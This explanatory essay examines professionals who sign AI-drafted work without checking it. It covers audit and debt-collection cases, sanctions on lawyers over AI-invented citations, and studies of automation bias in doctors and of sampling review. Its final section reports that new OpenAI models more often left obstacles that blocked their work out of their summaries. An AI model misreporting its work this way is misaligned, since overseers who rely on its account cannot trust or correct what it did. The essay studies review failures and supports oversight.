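The audit firm BF Borgers kept false records of review. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, over audits and reviews that companies had used in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. According to the SEC, Borgers had staff copy working papers from earlier audits, change the dates and present them as new. The papers described planning meetings that never took place and stated that Borgers and a second reviewer had approved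 the work when they had not. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and the SEC permanently barred both from practising before it as accountants.

An investor who read one of those audit reports could not have noticed this. Even an inspector with the whole file would have found the names, dates and approvals that auditing standards require. Comparing the file with the previous year's would have revealed more, because the same text would have appeared in both. An AI agent could make this kind of fraud harder to detect by writing new, plausible working papers for every audit.

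### Who looked behind the signatures

| Case | Task and volume | Time per item | How it came to light | Legal theory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clomon | Collection letters to about 1 million people a year | None | A debtor sued | Misleading a debtor about a lawyer's role | $1,000 plus legal costs |
| Bock | Debt lawsuits, 673 in one day | 4 seconds | A debtor sued and obtained computer records | The same | Won in 2014, set aside in 2016, won again in 2017 |
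| Hanna | More than 350,000 debt lawsuits in five years | A minute at most, allegedly | A federal agency sued | The same, plus misleading sworn statements | $3.1 million and a required review process, without admission |
| Reddy | More than 70,000 radiology reports in about eight months | Disputed | Federal investigators compared reports with access logs | Fraud and obstruction | Convicted in 2011, convictions vacated in 2013 |
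| Cigna | More than 300,000 rejected claims in two months | 1.2 seconds on average | Journalists obtained internal records | Denying patients the medical decision their plans promised | Some claims allowed to continue in 2025 |
| BF Borgers | Audits and reviews used in more than 1,500 filings | No reliable record | The SEC investigated | Fraud and breach of auditing standards | $14 million in penalties and permanent bars |

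Debtors, patients, journalists and federal officials challenged these signatures. None of the six cases began with a licensing or disciplinary body. This may partly reflect which cases are easy to find, since lawsuits and federal orders are public while much professional discipline starts with a private complaint.

Lawyers, at least, signed unreviewed work even though rules against it already existed. McNulty quoted a joint opinion from two New Jersey ethics committees on lawyers who let their staff send collection letters without reviewing the file themselves. The committees considered this deceitful and said it assists the unauthorised practice of law. A disciplinary body could have used those rules against a firm like Pressler, but only if it had learned of the practice, and the recipient of a signed complaint cannot tell that the lawyer spent four seconds on it.

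Debtors also had an unusual reason to find out whether a lawyer had reviewed the work, because the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act lets a debtor who wins recover legal fees. A lawyer can therefore afford to take a case over $9.42. The client in the overnight example, by contrast, would have to show that the unchecked motion had harmed them, which is difficult if the motion was good.

Even when someone investigated, the result came years later. Bock waited almost six years for the ruling that upheld his judgment. By the time the CFPB sued the Hanna firm, the firm had been filing lawsuits for five years, and most of the people it had sued had already settled or lost by default. An order about future lawsuits could not give them the review they should have had.

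Computer records were most useful when the volume was implausibly high and the signer accepted the numbers, as Gulko did. They would reveal much less about the partner in the overnight example, who signs one motion after reading it for twenty minutes. The firm's system would show that the partner had the document open for a believable length of time. To find out that nobody had checked the citations, an investigator would need to know whether anyone had opened the cited cases.

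## What has been punished in AI cases so far?

A citation to an invented case makes it much easier to prove that nobody checked a signed filing. The debtors and agencies that challenged collection lawyers needed computer records or internal evidence to show how little the lawyers had reviewed. A judge who looks up a citation and finds that the case does not exist needs no such evidence, because any lawyer who had tried to read the case would have discovered the same thing.

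By 13 January 2026, *Professional Responsibility Blog* had counted 527 cases in which courts complained about precedents that AI had invented. The total is now higher, since most of the decisions described below came later.

A judge who finds an invented case in a filing can impose a court sanction, such as a fine or a public reprimand, for what the lawyer did in that lawsuit. Professional discipline is a separate process that concerns the lawyer's right to practise. Judges can start it by reporting the lawyer to a disciplinary body. A Florida appeals court did this after finding at least 46 hallucinations (AI output that is invented or wrong) in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. After a referral, a disciplinary body makes its own decision, which can take more than a year.

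### An indefinite suspension in Ohio

On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, partly over a brief she had used AI to draft. Wilson had sued the city on behalf of a security company, and in April 2025 the city asked a federal court to dismiss the suit. Her brief opposing dismissal cited four cases that did not exist and misrepresented the significance of seven others, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), a report from the Ohio court's news service.

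The city told the judge about the problem roughly two weeks later. When Wilson was ordered to produce the four cases or explain why she couldn't, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a contempt hearing, she offered three other cases, from different years or courts or with slightly different names. She did not admit using AI until the judge asked her directly.

In October 2025 the federal court fined her $7,500 and ordered her to send copies of its order to her client, the local bar association and the state court where the lawsuit started. She agreed to pay in instalments of $250 a month, but by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026 she had paid nothing and had not sent the state court its copy.

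The false citations alone do not explain Wilson's indefinite suspension. The bar association's complaint covered five client matters, and in one of them a couple with a roofing dispute had won $625,000 from her for malpractice. The AI fine was about 1% of the more than $647,000 she owed in all, though money is only a rough guide to what mattered to the court. Even in the AI matter, the disciplinary board found that she had made an argument that the law did not support and had knowingly disobeyed a court. It is hard to tell what sanction she would have received for the brief alone.

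### Six months for two California lawyers

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, was much clearer about what it was punishing. Mike Singh Sethi, who apparently manages an immigration firm in Orange County, had signed an opening brief for three asylum seekers. According to the order in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the brief cited two cases that did not exist and attributed two quotations to real opinions that did not contain them.

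William Rounds, another lawyer at the firm, found the invented cases while preparing for oral argument. The government's lawyers had not flagged them. Sethi then filed a correction that called them typographical errors and replaced them with real cases that had similar names. "Eduardo v. Garland" became "Udo v. Garland", and "Lay v. Holder" became "Lai v. Holder". Neither real case supported the point in the brief. At the argument, Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI. After more questions, he conceded that the person who drafted the brief might have.

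That person was a law graduate without a licence. The firm employed such graduates to find authorities and write the legal arguments in its briefs, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases they cited. Sethi and Rounds later accepted that the graduates had probably used AI, against the firm's policy.

In June 2026 the court fined both lawyers $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. They had to send the order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether anyone used generative AI and, if so, which tool. The court sent its order to the State Bar of California, so further discipline could follow. The Fifth and Tenth Circuits had imposed similar sanctions in February, according to *Bloomberg Law has Ninth Circuit Warns of AI Hallucinated Briefs*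 (2026), a post on an appellate law blog.

Sethi broke the rules by signing and filing briefs with false citations, not by using AI, and both lawyers broke them by misleading the court about the cause. The Ninth Circuit attributed the severity of the penalty to this repeated lack of candour and said that an honest correction might have brought a lesser one. Rounds received the same fine and suspension as Sethi, even though his name was not on the briefs and the violations the court found against him all concerned candour.

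The clients won their case in November 2025, when the court granted their petition. The court disciplined their lawyers seven months later, so the discipline did not depend on harm to the clients.

The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, then suspended Sethi for the same six months, barring him from the immigration courts and from proceedings before the Department of Homeland Security. Sethi argued that a duty to disclose or verify AI work would be enough to protect the public, that he had made extensive changes, and that his clients would suffer. Writing for the board in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, Mullane (2026) rejected these arguments and called the claims about clients speculative and lacking in detail. The board's rules presume that it will follow a federal court's suspension, so both suspensions rest on the same findings. The second probably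 did more damage, though, because Sethi's firm mainly handles immigration matters.

### The Toronto lawyer who blamed her staff

Jisuh Lee, a Canadian lawyer, told a judge that her staff had used ChatGPT without her knowledge, when in fact she had used it herself. In spring 2025 Justice Frederick Myers of the Ontario Superior Court could not find several cases cited in her factum, the written argument for an urgent motion in a family dispute. Three of the four cases she cited did not exist and the other contradicted her argument, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Canadian lawyer ‘misled court on AI use’* (2026).

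Lee first denied using ChatGPT. After Myers ordered her to explain why he should not cite her for contempt, she wrote that her staff had used it. She later told him that a law student had prepared the document, the Law Gazette reports. Myers accepted her apology. Lee admitted the truth only after an investigator from the Law Society of Ontario, the province's legal regulator, asked her to name the staff member. She declined at first, but later said that she had no associate or student at the time and had written the factum herself under time pressure.

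On 16 July 2026 the Law Society Tribunal suspended her licence for six months and ordered her to pay C$10,000. According to *‘Out of character’* (Mach, 2026), this may be the first time a Canadian lawyer has lost their licence, even temporarily, partly because of citations invented by AI. The tribunal said using AI to prepare court papers is not misconduct in itself. It was "concerned" by her reckless reliance on the invented cases but "extremely troubled" by her repeated lies.

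Several things counted in Lee's favour. She had practised for 30 years without discipline, knew little about ChatGPT, and had kept working unpaid for a client with little money after legal aid withdrew. Contempt proceedings were also still pending. She and the regulator had jointly proposed six months, and the tribunal accepted this after considering whether the penalty should be more severe.

Lee's false story described a failure of supervision, and it worked for a while. If courts are more lenient with a lawyer who didn't know about the AI than with one who used it, lawyers have a reason to blame their staff. Lee worked alone, so one question from the investigator exposed her. At a firm with 50 associates, an investigator would need the AI system's records to find out who gave it the task.

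Ontario's court rules require every factum to include a statement that the lawyer is satisfied the authorities are authentic, as the law firm McCarthy Tétrault points out in its commentary on Lee's case. Like the certifications some American judges require, the statement protects the court only if the lawyer checks the authorities before making it.

The same tribunal dealt with another AI case a month earlier. Shahryar Mazaheri, already suspended over alleged mortgage fraud, represented himself in two motions, one to lift the suspension and the other to exclude evidence and replace the panel. He used the chatbot Grok to prepare papers that cited invented and irrelevant decisions. *Ontario lawyer ordered to pay $31,150 after submitting AI-fabricated case law*, by the journalist Wilson (2026), reports that both motions failed and that the panel ordered him to pay C$31,150 in costs, treating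 his irresponsible use of AI as a significantly aggravating factor. The amount is three times what Lee paid, but it covers the cost of the motions, and another panel will decide whether Mazaheri committed misconduct.

### Two Justice Department lawyers

Rudy Renfer was a federal government lawyer in North Carolina, defending a military health plan's limits on weight-loss drugs. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, noticed that Renfer's brief contained fabricated quotations. According to the order in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the brief also cited page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295.

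Renfer first said he had included incorrect citations inadvertently. At a hearing on 10 March 2026, he said he had accidentally overwritten his draft, panicked and had AI rewrite it. He said that when he filed the new version, he believed he had reviewed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* (2026). Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers concluded that Renfer had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations. He said the misconduct and lack of candour would ordinarily justify serious sanctions, but limited the penalty to a public reprimand because Renfer had already suffered professional consequences, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics* page.

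Renfer also left his job as a result. He told the court that he was resigning, but Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026) reports that the office let him go.

On 17 November 2026 the Justice Department's internal ethics office published anonymous summaries of two AI cases. Raw Story, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that one matches Renfer's case. The office found that the lawyer in that case had broken the rules "knowingly and intentionally". The other lawyer had uploaded documents to a public AI program in breach of a protective order, which restricts who may see evidence. The office called this reckless. This is the only case here that is purely about confidentiality, with no false citation or lie reported.

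Neither referral is bar discipline yet. The ethics office sent both cases to another unit in the department, which can make recommendations to state bars, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026).

### Who was punished, and for what

| Lawyer | Who used the AI | Court sanction | Professional discipline | What the outcome rested on besides false citations |
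|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wilson | $7,500 fine | Indefinite suspension of licence | Evasions, disobeying a court, and four other client matters |
| Sethi | Probably unlicensed staff | $2,500 fine | Six-month suspension by the appeals court, matched by the immigration board | Lack of candour, which accounted for most of the severity |
| Rounds | Probably unlicensed staff | $2,500 fine | Six-month suspension by the appeals court | Lack of candour only |
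| Lee | Lee | Contempt case pending in July 2026 | Six-month suspension of licence | Repeated lies, which the tribunal considered worse than the citations |
| Mazaheri | Mazaheri | None; a disciplinary tribunal ordered C$31,150 in costs | None for the AI use | Two failed motions |
| Renfer | Renfer | Public reprimand | Internal referral, apparently | Lack of candour, offset by the loss of his job |
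| Unnamed Justice Department lawyer | Apparently the lawyer | None reported | Internal referral | Uploading protected documents; no false citation reported |

The Ninth Circuit's penalties do not fit fully in either column, because an appeals court decides who may practise before it but does not issue law licences.

In most of these cases the person who used the AI also signed the paper, so nobody had to decide whether a supervisor was responsible for someone else's work. None of the penalties was for failing to tell a client about AI, but courts did make Wilson, Sethi and Rounds send the orders against them to their clients as part of the punishment. Those clients therefore learned about the AI from a court order, after their lawyer's credibility had been damaged.

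There are good reasons to punish lying more heavily than carelessness. A lawyer who admits at once that a case is invented saves the judge and the other side hours of searching, and harsh penalties for lawyers who admit their mistakes would encourage cover-ups. But supervision rules are meant to stop lawyers from signing unread work, and because these cases also involved lying, they are a poor guide to what a lawyer risks by signing unread work and then confessing promptly.

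In a case before the State Bar of California, a lawyer accused of using nonexistent citations drafted with AI asked to enter the bar's alternative discipline programme. The judge refused because the lawyer had offered no grounds for it and she was unsure there could be any, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*. Her refusal suggests she considered ordinary discipline appropriate for such an accusation, though she had not decided whether it was true.

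### What the supervisors knew and did

Sethi came closest to being punished as a supervisor. Licensed lawyers at his firm prepared the statement of facts for each brief, and the unlicensed graduates did the rest. The firm required the graduates to check their own citations. Sethi reviewed the finished briefs but said he did not normally vet the citations and had not known that anyone was using AI.

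The Ninth Circuit held that neither point excused him, but it punished him as the signer. Under the court's rules, anyone who signs a filing attests that they have reviewed it and are responsible for its accuracy, however it was prepared. The judges mentioned supervision only in a footnote, where they said the firm's system of delegation "may have violated" California's rules on supervising nonlawyers and on unauthorised practice.

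That footnote is still useful for thinking about AI agents. A lawyer may rely on an unlicensed assistant's preparatory work if they merge it into their own work. The judges said that Sethi and Rounds could not have done this without reading the cases. An AI agent is also unlicensed, so by the same reasoning the associate in the overnight example did not make the agent's research their own by tidying the prose.

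The partner in that example probably would not be responsible under Model Rule 5.1 for unchecked citations that the associate never mentioned. Punishing the signer also avoids this problem. Sethi's signature made him responsible for the false citations even if he knew nothing about the AI. The court also expects the signer to have read every authority, whereas California's legislature removed the word "read" from the citation rule in SB 574.

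But this applies only to lawyers who sign papers for a court. If an associate signs the motion, the managing partner who bought the agent and never trained anyone to use it hasn't attested to anything. It also doesn't cover contracts or letters of advice, which no judge will see unless a dispute arises.

The firm's ban on AI may have made its review worse, because an unenforced ban can make supervisors more confident in the work without making it safer. Sethi and Rounds said they had not suspected AI because the firm prohibited it. A graduate who used it anyway would have had good reason to hide it, and the lawyers had no way of noticing because they did not read the cases.

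Judges have also begun to question the supervisors of prosecutors and government lawyers. In Renfer's case, the court had its first order served on the US attorney, who heads his office, and on the first assistant. In March the judge told senior leaders to explain why the whole office should not share responsibility, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing*. Boyle, the US attorney, sent all his lawyers a memo telling them to personally verify every quotation or proposition in the source. *More Than a Fine*, on the law firm Klemchuk's blog, reports that he also required each of them to complete two courses on professional conduct by the end of the month. Personal verification is the right check, but how much the memo changes depends on whether anyone samples the office's briefs to see if the lawyers are doing it.

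In August 2026 a California appeals court appointed a judge to investigate what led to AI errors in four criminal cases in Nevada County (Johnson, 2026, *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*). One question is whether the district attorney should face sanctions. The investigation could reveal more about supervision than the Sethi case, because errors in four prosecutions raise the question of how the whole office checks its work.

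### Why invented citations fill the record

False citations dominate these cases partly because they are easy to find. The person suing in Renfer's case had no lawyer and still caught the fabricated quotations. Wilson's opponent caught hers in about two weeks. Exposing an invented case also helps the opponent, since the judge will trust the other side less.

Nobody has the same reason to report a missed argument. If an agent overlooks the best defence in a contract dispute, the opponent benefits from keeping quiet, the judge usually decides on the arguments the parties made, and the client may never learn that there was a better defence.

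The Ninth Circuit drew a similar distinction between fabrications, where the case or quotation does not exist, and inaccuracies, where a real source does not support the claim. The judges thought inaccuracies could be more dangerous in the long run because finding them often takes close reading. The order cites 2024 tests in which one leading legal research tool gave fabricated or inaccurate answers to 17% of questions and another did so for 33%, though current tools may well do better.

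Sethi's reply brief, for example, cited a real case for the point that small translation errors do not make an asylum seeker untruthful, but the case was about a late request to reopen proceedings. The judges listed this error only after the oral argument, when the invented cases had already given them a reason to look closely. They also found invented cases in two of Sethi's other appeals, including "Eduardo v. Garland" again.

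Uneven detection can greatly distort the record. Suppose AI causes serious errors in 1,000 briefs, of which 100 cite an invented case and 900 miss an important argument. If courts learn of 80% of the invented cases and 2% of the missed arguments, they will see 80 invented cases and 18 missed arguments. Invented cases would then make up 82% of the known errors but only 10% of all errors. These numbers are hypothetical, but any large difference in detection rates would have a similar effect.

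A drop in the number of invented cases would not show that lawyers had started checking. Newer models produce fewer fabrications, according to the order, so the number could fall even if lawyers read no more of what they sign than before.

Every decision described here concerns a lawyer, but that is little evidence of how often accountants, doctors and nurses sign AI work without checking it. An opponent and a judge read court papers closely, and the papers are usually public. Audit files and messages to patients don't get this scrutiny. Deloitte's invented references were discovered because the Australian government had published the report and an academic looked up its sources. The patient with the swollen ankle received only the reply, which cited no sources she could check.

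## Can a reviewer catch an AI agent's mistakes?

Court decisions record only the mistakes that somebody caught, so they can't show what share of mistakes reviewers catch. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in AI drafts, giving the drafts to professionals and counting the errors they miss. Most such experiments have tested doctors, usually with a chatbot that produces one text at a time. Its output is probably easier to check than an agent's overnight work.

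### Doctors editing AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the swollen-ankle example. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One got a medicine's name wrong, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

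In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, roughly a fifth or more must have edited the message and still left the error in. The associate in the overnight motion example similarly tidied the prose without opening the cases.

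The doctors liked the drafts. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

This was a small simulation, and doctors may take more care with real patients. It also had no comparison group of doctors writing replies from scratch, who might have overlooked the clot too. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. If errors are rarer in a working clinic, doctors there may be less alert to them.

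### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own checking would have shown it to be wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. A nurse makes an error of commission if she approves the ankle reply even though the message mentions only one ankle, and an error of omission if she never asks about a recent operation because the draft didn't mention it.

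Wrong suggestions from AI can greatly reduce even specialists' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

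These figures do not predict error rates in practice, because no real AI system was involved and 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 is far more than a hospital would tolerate. In an older study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. Some patients received drugs they did not need as a result, but the clinicians seem to have caught most of the errors.

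Mostly correct work is hard to check, partly because relaxing is a fairly sensible response to success. A reviewer who has opened 200 citations and found them all correct has some evidence that the tool is reliable, and the next check will probably find nothing either. A regular AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

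Rare errors are also harder to spot, even when the reviewer looks for them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that people inspecting for rare targets miss a disproportionate share of them, and argues that more accurate AI can therefore take more work to verify. If one draft in 200 is dangerous and a nurse reads 80 a day, she will see a dangerous one about every two and a half days, and it will look like the others.

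Fluent writing may make an AI agent's mistakes harder to catch. A supervisor can often tell from a muddled paragraph in a memo that the junior who wrote it did not understand the case. AI systems write wrong paragraphs as smoothly as right ones, so the supervisor doesn't get that warning. This explanation is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly.

People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. An explanation from the system does not reliably prevent this, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more. A lawyer who asks an agent why it chose a case will usually get a persuasive paragraph, whether or not the case supports the point.

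### When AI advice helps and when it harms

Training doctors to question AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial held in Pakistan in summer 2025, tested 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

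*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that doctors with sound AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI.

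The 14-point average probably understates the harm from a wrong answer, because both groups had sound advice in the other three cases. If both groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no AI.

Good AI advice can help a great deal. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk announcement from the Saudi university KAUST, reports that AI-literacy training improved diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points in another trial. This appears to be the trial of 60 licensed doctors in Pakistan described in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. All 60 had received training, so access to the AI may explain much of the gain.

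*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made them much more likely to reach the right decision, while incorrect support made them less accurate than they were without AI. Whether a clinic benefits overall therefore depends on how often its AI is right and how often its staff notice when it is wrong.

Doctors also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant improvement when doctors could use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Medical Economics reports a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and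 AI did no better than the AI alone. One reason may be that people, especially highly trained experts, tend to override a system's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. Simply requiring reviewers to be more suspicious could therefore make some work worse.

Evidence from working clinics is more reassuring than the planted-error experiments. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed audit logs for 75 health professionals at a New York health system and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI drafts they received. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, the researchers did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not.

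So doctors do not copy everything an AI gives them, but neither result shows that they catch its errors. A doctor may discard a draft because it is too long and send another that misses a clot. Rejecting drafts also takes time. The New York system produced drafts for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. Dartmouth researchers compared AI drafts with what doctors would write, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). Shryock (2026) reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts often created more editing work than they saved.

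Human review has produced clear gains when it happens during the work instead of after it. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tested a system for AI-assisted social science that stops for human approval at set points. People found many weaknesses earlier, or stopped the project before a weak result went further. The gain was largest on an unfamiliar historical dataset, where the AI was probably weakest. Many projects still failed the hardest test, whether the data could support a claim about cause and effect.

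### How often current tools are wrong

How much review a tool needs depends on its error rate, and nobody has published a reliable error rate for most professional work. Williams (2026), who works for a New York appeals court, explains in *From Process to Evidence* that a lawyer needs to know how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. The studies of legal AI he reviewed measure only how often particular tools fail. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available, although its members have a duty to vet their tools.

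The 17% and 33% error rates from 2024 that the Ninth Circuit cited are too old to describe current legal research tools.

A more recent test shows that serious errors have not disappeared. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three AI systems 60 cases on Indian contract law, including a change in the statute that older sources would get wrong. They counted only wrong verdicts for which the system rated its own confidence at nine or ten out of ten:

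| System | Confident wrong verdicts | Number of cases out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 6.7% | 4 |
| Perplexity | 15.0% | 9 |
| Meta AI | 31.7% | 19 |

These are general-purpose products, not legal research tools, and OpenAI has released better models since GPT-5.2. The cases were also harder than a random selection of legal questions. But the figures count only wrong answers given confidently, so the total error rates may be higher. A reviewer could not have relied on a confident tone to decide which answers to check.

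Errors can be rare on simple financial work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI systems wrote briefs giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, based on quarterly reports filed after the models' training. All 120 drafts were correct, so a planned test that depended on some of them being wrong could not be run.

That experiment is also the nearest thing to a study of audit review, but its reviewer was an AI system. The researchers planted a single wrong figure in some drafts, such as a number from another company or one with two digits swapped, and let the reviewer look up lines in the original statements. The results are informative about AI reviewers but not about a tired audit manager during busy season. Evidence on lawyers is just as thin. Williams cites a case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's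 written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. One case shows that review can fail, but not how often.

Until someone runs Biro's experiment with lawyers and auditors, the medical results are the best available guide. Reviewers may do better than those results suggest at checking citations, which is quick and gives a definite answer, but worse at spotting a missing argument.

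### Forty drafts a day

Even a reviewer who knows what to look for needs time. If an agent at a law firm produced 40 contracts a day, and checking each one properly against the client's file took 30 minutes, reviewing a day's contracts would take 20 hours.

- **Time needed:** 40 × 30 minutes = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours.
- **Time available:** 8 hours ÷ 40 drafts = 12 minutes each.
- **Serious errors:** if 10% of the drafts contain one, 40 × 0.10 = 4 a day.
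- **Errors that get through:** if the 12-minute review catches 60% of them, 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 a day, or eight in a five-day week.

These numbers are hypothetical, and the 60% catch rate is high compared with that of Biro's doctors, who missed two-thirds of the errors on average. At their rate, about 2.7 errors would get through each day. The 12 minutes is also far longer than the four seconds that a debt-collection lawyer spent on Daniel Bock's file.

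The reviewer could instead check 16 drafts properly and send the other 24 unread. If the 16 are chosen at random, this is worse than skimming all 40, because the unread drafts would contain an average of 2.4 serious errors a day. It works only if the reviewer can guess which drafts contain the errors. If the riskiest 16 contain more than 60% of the errors, and a full check catches every error in them, this approach would protect clients better than skimming.

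A better agent reduces the number of faulty contracts more than a better reviewer does. If only 1% of the drafts contained a serious error, the firm would send out 0.4 faulty contracts a day without any review. That is a quarter of the number that got through when a lawyer spent 12 minutes on each draft from the less accurate agent. This is a strong argument for choosing tools carefully, though an uncomfortable one for a profession that relies on a lawyer's signature as a safeguard.

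But the one contract in 100 could be the one that ruins a client, and a firm that reads nothing will not notice when an update makes the agent worse. People also tend to produce more drafts when drafting takes less work. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency whose applications triple because of AI while better screening halves its error rate. The agency then makes 1.5 times as many harmful approvals, so the public is worse off even though each review has improved.

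### What a clean sample proves

When there is too much work to check in full, a firm can check a random sample. Opinion 512 allows lawyers to rely on a tool after testing it on a subset, but it does not specify how much they can conclude from a test that finds no errors. Such a test proves less than most people would guess.

Suppose an AI agent has reviewed 2,000 contracts for a client buying a company. A lawyer picks 60 of the reviews at random, checks them fully and finds no errors. How many of the 2,000 reviews could still contain errors?

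If the true error rate is p, each contract has a 1 − p chance of being correct, and the chance that all 60 are correct is (1 − p)⁶⁰. If p were 5%, this would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so a sample with no errors would be unlikely but possible. If p were 10%, the chance would be less than 0.2%, so the lawyer who found no errors could safely rule out a rate that high.

The usual convention is to rule out any error rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. For a sample of n contracts, the highest rate that survives is the one for which:

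(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a lawyer checks 60 of 2,000 contracts and finds no errors, the statisticians' rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, at 95% confidence. That allows about 100 wrong contracts among the 2,000. The true number may well be zero, but the sample can't establish that. To bring the limit down to 1%, the lawyer would have to check 300 contracts and find no errors, which would still allow 20 wrong contracts.

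By the same rule, a lawyer who checked 40 of 400 lease summaries and found no errors could still have about 27 wrong summaries among the other 360. If each of the 120 correct financial briefs counts as an independent test, the error rate could still be as high as 2.5%.

The calculation also assumes that the lawyer catches every error in the sample. If the lawyer catches only 60% of them, the limit rises from 5% to about 8%, or 160 contracts. The sample also has to be random. Sixty contracts from the top of one folder might all use the same template, and the agent could have read that template correctly while misreading another.

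Williams argues that sampling statistics do not apply to generated documents. When software sorts a fixed set of emails by relevance, a lawyer can check a sample to estimate the share it got wrong. But each generated brief is a separate piece of writing, and a lawyer who checks one learns little about the next. He is right about the overnight motion, since no sample of other motions can show whether this one missed the best argument. His claim goes too far for repetitive work, though. A clinic that sends 10,000 routine replies a month from the same agent can sample them and estimate how many were wrong that month, although the error rate may not hold after the agent's next update.

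### Relying on the agent's own account

The nurse with the ankle message could compare the draft with what the patient wrote. An agent's supervisor often has less to check the work against. If the agent spent the night running searches, opening files and changing its plan several times, the supervisor is likely to start with the agent's summary of what it did, and may never look further.

Those summaries can leave out what went wrong. OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two of its tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers this under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

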